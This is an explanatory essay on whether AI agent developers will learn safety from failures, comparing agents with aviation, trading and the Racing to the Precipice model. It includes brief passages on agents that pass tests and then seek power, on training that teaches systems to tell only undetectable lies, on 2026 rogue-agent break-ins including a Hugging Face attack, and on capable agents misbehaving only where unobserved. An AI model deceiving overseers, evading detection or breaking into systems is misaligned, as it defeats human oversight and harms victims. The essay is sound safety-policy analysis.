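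This reasoning works for failures that happen often enough to annoy people. For rare ones, an agent can become much more useful without becoming much more dependable. Rabanser and colleagues, who include Narayanan and Kapoor, tested 15 models released over two years and found that reliability had improved only slightly while accuracy rose. One of their measures is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task. If it succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts, its score for that task is

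consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that always succeeds or always fails scores 1. Companies kept buying the newer agents even though their reliability had improved only slightly, so they evidently don't insist on reliability before paying for capability. But the study's overall reliability score leaves out safety, so it doesn't show that the agents remained just as likely to cause a disaster.

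Carlsmith is most worried about agents that behave well in every test and then seek power in ways nobody intended. He imagines scientists who breed chimpanzees cleverer than people and keep them in a laboratory, where the chimpanzees design vaccines and political strategies in return for food. Everyone knows the chimpanzees might seize power if they got the chance. But when a pandemic starts or an election approaches, some people will want to use them outside the laboratory, and anyone who refuses may lose to rivals who use them.

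The third premise also requires nearly every developer to be careful. Suppose 20 companies could release a dangerous agent, and each has a 95% chance of holding it back. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one releases it is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Developers may also fix the symptom instead of the cause. Carlsmith warns that if they penalize a system whenever they catch it lying, they may teach it to tell only the lies they can't detect.

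### Racing to be first

A careful developer may be tempted to cut corners if a less careful one is about to overtake it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, use a simple model to work out how far rivals would go. Several teams are competing to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

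score = skill − safety

The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and nobody knows how skilled anyone is. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/μ. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

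*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own skill, and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
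| Its own skill | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's skill | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity make a disaster more likely in all of these cases. Knowing more about skill is also more dangerous than knowing nothing, because it gives a weak team a reason to gamble and a leader with a close rival a reason to drop precautions. The danger falls when skill matters more. If μ, which sets how much skill matters, were 2, two bitter rivals who knew nobody's skill would take every precaution.

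The percentages follow from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. The model has one race and one winner, with no customers, courts or regulators, and no chance to learn from a disaster. That might describe a contest to build the first AI able to dominate all the others, but it doesn't fit the market for coding agents well, since several companies sell similar products and customers can switch if one performs badly.

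Races like this have ended before. *AI as Normal Technology* lists American steamboats, meatpacking, mining and early aviation among the industries in which companies once competed by neglecting safety. They could do so because other people bore the consequences and customers couldn't judge safety. The race stopped once regulation made the companies bear those consequences. Carlsmith also notes that drug companies gain a lot from being first but don't seem to race to the bottom on safety, possibly because of regulation, liability and market pressure.

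Narayanan and Kapoor think self-driving cars fit the same pattern, since cautious Waymo is ahead while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit are gone. They are probably right that losing its permits held Cruise back. But they compare only four companies, and software agents rarely need the permits that robotaxis do. Their own counterexample is social media, where it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm. Competition from TikTok pushed rivals to rely more on such algorithms, and regulators were slow to act.

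After the 2026 break-ins, Kapoor and Narayanan admitted in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026) that they had been "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions. They believe known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, and they want the law to make companies clearly liable for what their agents do. But they also think the break-ins support their view that dangers appear gradually, because the agents were still bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm.

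Both points seem right, and the first weakens the optimistic argument more. If OpenAI could have prevented the attack with known methods, then foresight alone didn't make it careful enough, even though it had a lot to lose.

### How aviation learned from crashes

Commercial aviation relies much less on companies' foresight. U.S. airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The Board investigates but does not regulate airlines, so it has no earlier approvals of its own to defend. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can then order a design change or ground every plane of a given type. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA program, and doing so gives them some protection from penalties.

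In January 2013, a battery caught fire in a parked Boeing 787 in Boston. Nine days later, a battery fault forced another 787 to make an emergency landing in Japan. Nobody had died, but the FAA grounded American 787s that day and other countries followed. Boeing added insulation between the battery's cells and enclosed the battery in a steel box that vented smoke outside the plane. Airlines began flying the 787 again a little over three months after the grounding.

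An investigation achieves much less if nobody has to act on its findings. In 1972, the rear cargo door of a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 blew out over Ontario and part of the cabin floor collapsed, but the crew landed safely. The National Transportation Safety Board recommended changes to the door and floor. The FAA accepted the manufacturer's promise to fix the door instead of ordering the work. Two years later, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 that had not received all the promised changes lost the same kind of door near Paris and crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA ordered a thorough redesign only after that crash.

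Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague estimated that a passenger's chance of dying on a commercial flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines, navigation and weather forecasts explain some of the decline, but investigators also had decades of accidents to learn from.

### How the 737 MAX got through

The 737 MAX had a new automatic system, MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. It relied on one sensor at a time, so a faulty one could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the system more powerful during development, but many FAA officials responsible for the plane did not know this. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees.

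Business pressure led Boeing to suppress many of its safety activities, according to *Unsafe at any AUC*. The company argued to regulators that a system similar to the MAX's had worked well on a military tanker. But the tanker's version used two sensors, and Boeing did not tell pilots about key differences in the MAX. Good performance in one setting was weak evidence of how the system would behave in another, and the same is true for an agent that has worked well on a copy of a database.

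In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia and killed 189 people. Investigators soon suspected a faulty sensor, and within ten days the FAA had reminded airlines how pilots should respond. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That December, an FAA analysis estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. If 4,800 planes each flew 90,000 hours, that would be

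15 / (4,800 × 90,000) ≈ 35 per billion flight hours

In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed and killed 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States did the same two days after that.

U.S. airlines could not fly the MAX again until late 2020. Boeing reduced the autonomy of MCAS, which now compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate a problem, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. The redesign did not fix problems elsewhere at Boeing. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX because workers had left out four bolts. The FAA grounded 171 planes the next day, far faster than it had acted after the first MAX crash in 2018.

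Investigators traced the likely cause of the Lion Air crash within weeks, but the FAA delayed grounding the plane because it trusted pilots to cope until the software fix was ready. A developer who responds to an agent's severe failure by telling users to supervise it better is also relying on people to handle the problem, but with less reason, since few users have training comparable to a pilot's.

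### Automated trading after 2010

Trading algorithms usually follow fixed rules, whereas today's agents are built on language models. But trading algorithms, like agents, act without anyone approving each step, and they can lose money faster than people can react.

On May 6, 2010, an investment company used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The company set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other algorithms passed the contracts rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the selling algorithm sell even faster. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Some shares briefly traded for a cent, and exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five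 seconds.

This became known as the Flash Crash. Everyone could see it, but regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a trader in London, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he did not intend to fill. Economists still disagree about how much his orders and the original sale contributed.

Regulators didn't wait for a complete explanation before adding controls:

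| Control | First applied | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses for individual shares | 2010 | Stopped trading for five minutes after a 10% move; price bands later replaced it |
| Market access rule | 2011 | Makes brokers check orders against financial limits before they reach an exchange |
| Stricter market-wide pauses | 2013 | Halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls by 7%, 13% or 20% in a day |

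The market access rule was already in force on August 1, 2012, when a faulty software installation nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a large American trading firm. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old function that kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

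Before trading opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. During the failure, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. Knight survived only because investors put in $400 million within days. Another firm bought it the following year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later fined Knight $12 million for inadequate controls, in its first case under the market access rule.

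In 2014, the SEC required exchanges and other important trading systems to test their technology and report serious failures. Firms and exchanges also adopted "kill switches" to cut off malfunctioning algorithms. If somebody at Knight had ordered a halt at once, and it had taken effect within the 35 seconds that OpenAI now allows itself, the firm would have lost about $6 million at the rate it was losing money.

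These changes did little to reduce the autonomy of individual trades. Algorithms still do most of the trading in American shares, without a person approving each order. But they now work within limits on price, volume and credit that their operators can't freely remove. The limits have also caused problems, as on August 24, 2015, when nearly 1,300 trading pauses made some funds harder to price. But in March 2020, the market-wide pause stopped trading four times, and the market reopened each time.

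Safer designs after failures seem the most likely future for many software agents. A company that gains from an agent's speed will resist approving every action, but it may accept a spending limit, a separate test database or an automatic halt, as Replit's customers did after the 2025 deletion. Exchanges could impose limits on everyone who traded on them, but an agent that works inside a company's own systems has no such gatekeeper, except perhaps the provider of its model.

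### When failure teaches

These cases suggest that failures lead to safer designs when five conditions hold:

1. The failure is visible to people outside the company that caused it.
2. Investigators can trace it to a cause.
3. The victims and the industry survive it and can make repairs.
4. Similar failures happen often enough to show whether a repair worked.
5. Someone who can change the design bears the cost of leaving it alone.

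The DC-10 that landed safely met the first three conditions, but its manufacturer had too little to lose by delaying a fix. The cause of the Flash Crash was much harder to trace, so regulators limited the damage a crash could do, whatever its cause.

A repair may fail, and developers can find out sooner when failures are frequent. The $2 agent has about 77 severe failures among its 10,000 users every four weeks. If a new design halved that rate, a developer who heard of every failure would see about 38 and quickly know that the design had worked. But if agents caused a catastrophe for society once in 20 years on average, and a new design made it once in 40, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from 61% to 78%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence that the design had helped. Developers have to learn about such dangers from near misses and tests.

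| Failure | Visible and traceable? | Survivable? | Repeated? | Who bears the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday coding mistake | Usually | Yes | Constantly | The user, and the developer if customers leave |
| Deleted database | Usually | With good backups | Across all users | Mostly the user and its customers |
| Robotaxi crash | Yes | For the company, usually | Yes, except for deaths | The company that designs and runs the car |
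| Leaked data | Often neither | Usually | Probably | Mostly the people in the data |
| Break-in during a test | Sometimes only months later | So far | Yes, in 2026 | The victim, and increasingly the developer |
| Catastrophe for society | Visible, though perhaps hard to trace | Perhaps not | Too rarely to learn from | Everyone |

Robotaxis come closest to aviation in how failures lead to safer designs. Everyday coding mistakes should also keep declining because developers see so many of them. Data leaks are the most worrying routine failure because their harm, like that of social media, is hard to trace.

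Institutions can improve these conditions, but slowly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) compares the Hugging Face attack with the Morris worm, a program that a graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the internet. The worm spread out of control and reached about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. Within weeks, Carnegie Mellon University announced an emergency response team, but it started with four part-time workers. Experts then spent about 15 years building the trust and common standards that let such teams cooperate internationally.

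The essay treats accidents as useful when people can understand them, because a deliberate attacker won't explain what happened. But companies still mostly disclose agents' misbehavior voluntarily, whereas airlines have to report crashes. Requiring companies to report serious incidents, including those during testing, would probably make failures more visible than promises would.

People can also draw different lessons from the same accident that suit their own interests. After the attack, Hugging Face complained that it had to defend itself with Chinese models because it could not use the best American ones. Nvidia responded by launching an alliance of more than 40 organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* describes the alliance as mostly lobbying for open models. An independent investigator would help settle whether the attack showed a need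 for open models, tighter containment or both.

Other measures make failures easier to survive. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, before restricting which models companies may release. They point out that people defended the internet against worms with better software, faster repairs and rewards for reporting weaknesses. They focus mostly on deliberate misuse, but a hospital that can restore its records is also safer from an agent's mistakes. They admit that the federal government has been slow to make such investments.

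Failures may become harder to see as agents improve. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to misbehave less often where people would catch them, whether or not their aims have improved. A falling number of incidents could mean that agents are safer or that they are better at avoiding detection. Even clear warnings may not lead to adequate action. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and governments have yet to solve climate change.

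### Whose tolerance an agent should follow

Developers also have to decide how willing an agent should be to take risks for its user. A proxy agent copies the user's attitude to risk. For an off-the-shelf tool, the developer chooses a fixed or tightly limited attitude to risk, much as a carmaker decides when the airbags inflate.

Suppose an agent could save its user $50 in storage by deleting old files, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the files are the only copies of something worth $20,000. The expected loss is $20, so a user who cares only about the average outcome would want them deleted. A cautious user might count a large loss as three times as bad, which raises the weighted expected loss to $60, and would rather keep them. If the files belong to the user, a proxy agent should treat these two people differently, since most people are somewhat averse to risk and the cautious user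 isn't making a mistake.

If the files belong to the user's customers, the user's appetite for risk gives the agent no right to delete anything.

Developers would also find it hard to measure a user's attitude to risk. People's behavior is generally better evidence than their choices in hypothetical gambles. But most users have never seen a severe failure, and may skip backups for that reason alone. A proxy agent that learned from this behavior would copy the user's ignorance of the odds along with their taste for risk. People's descriptions of their general attitude to risk, together with their track records, are more reliable than their hypothetical choices, but still too vague to support a finely tuned model of each person. Developers might do better to let users choose among a few settings, such as "cautious" and "bold", and explain what each lets the agent do.

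Financial markets already combine the two approaches. A trader can follow a cautious strategy or a reckless one, but the broker's limits and the exchange's trading halts apply to both. An agent could follow its user's preferences when only the user's money or files are at stake, and require approval or refuse when a mistake could seriously harm someone else. Developers will probably offer the adjustable part on their own, because customers want it. Customers have less reason to pay for limits that protect other people, so those limits are more likely to come from regulators, insurers or large buyers.
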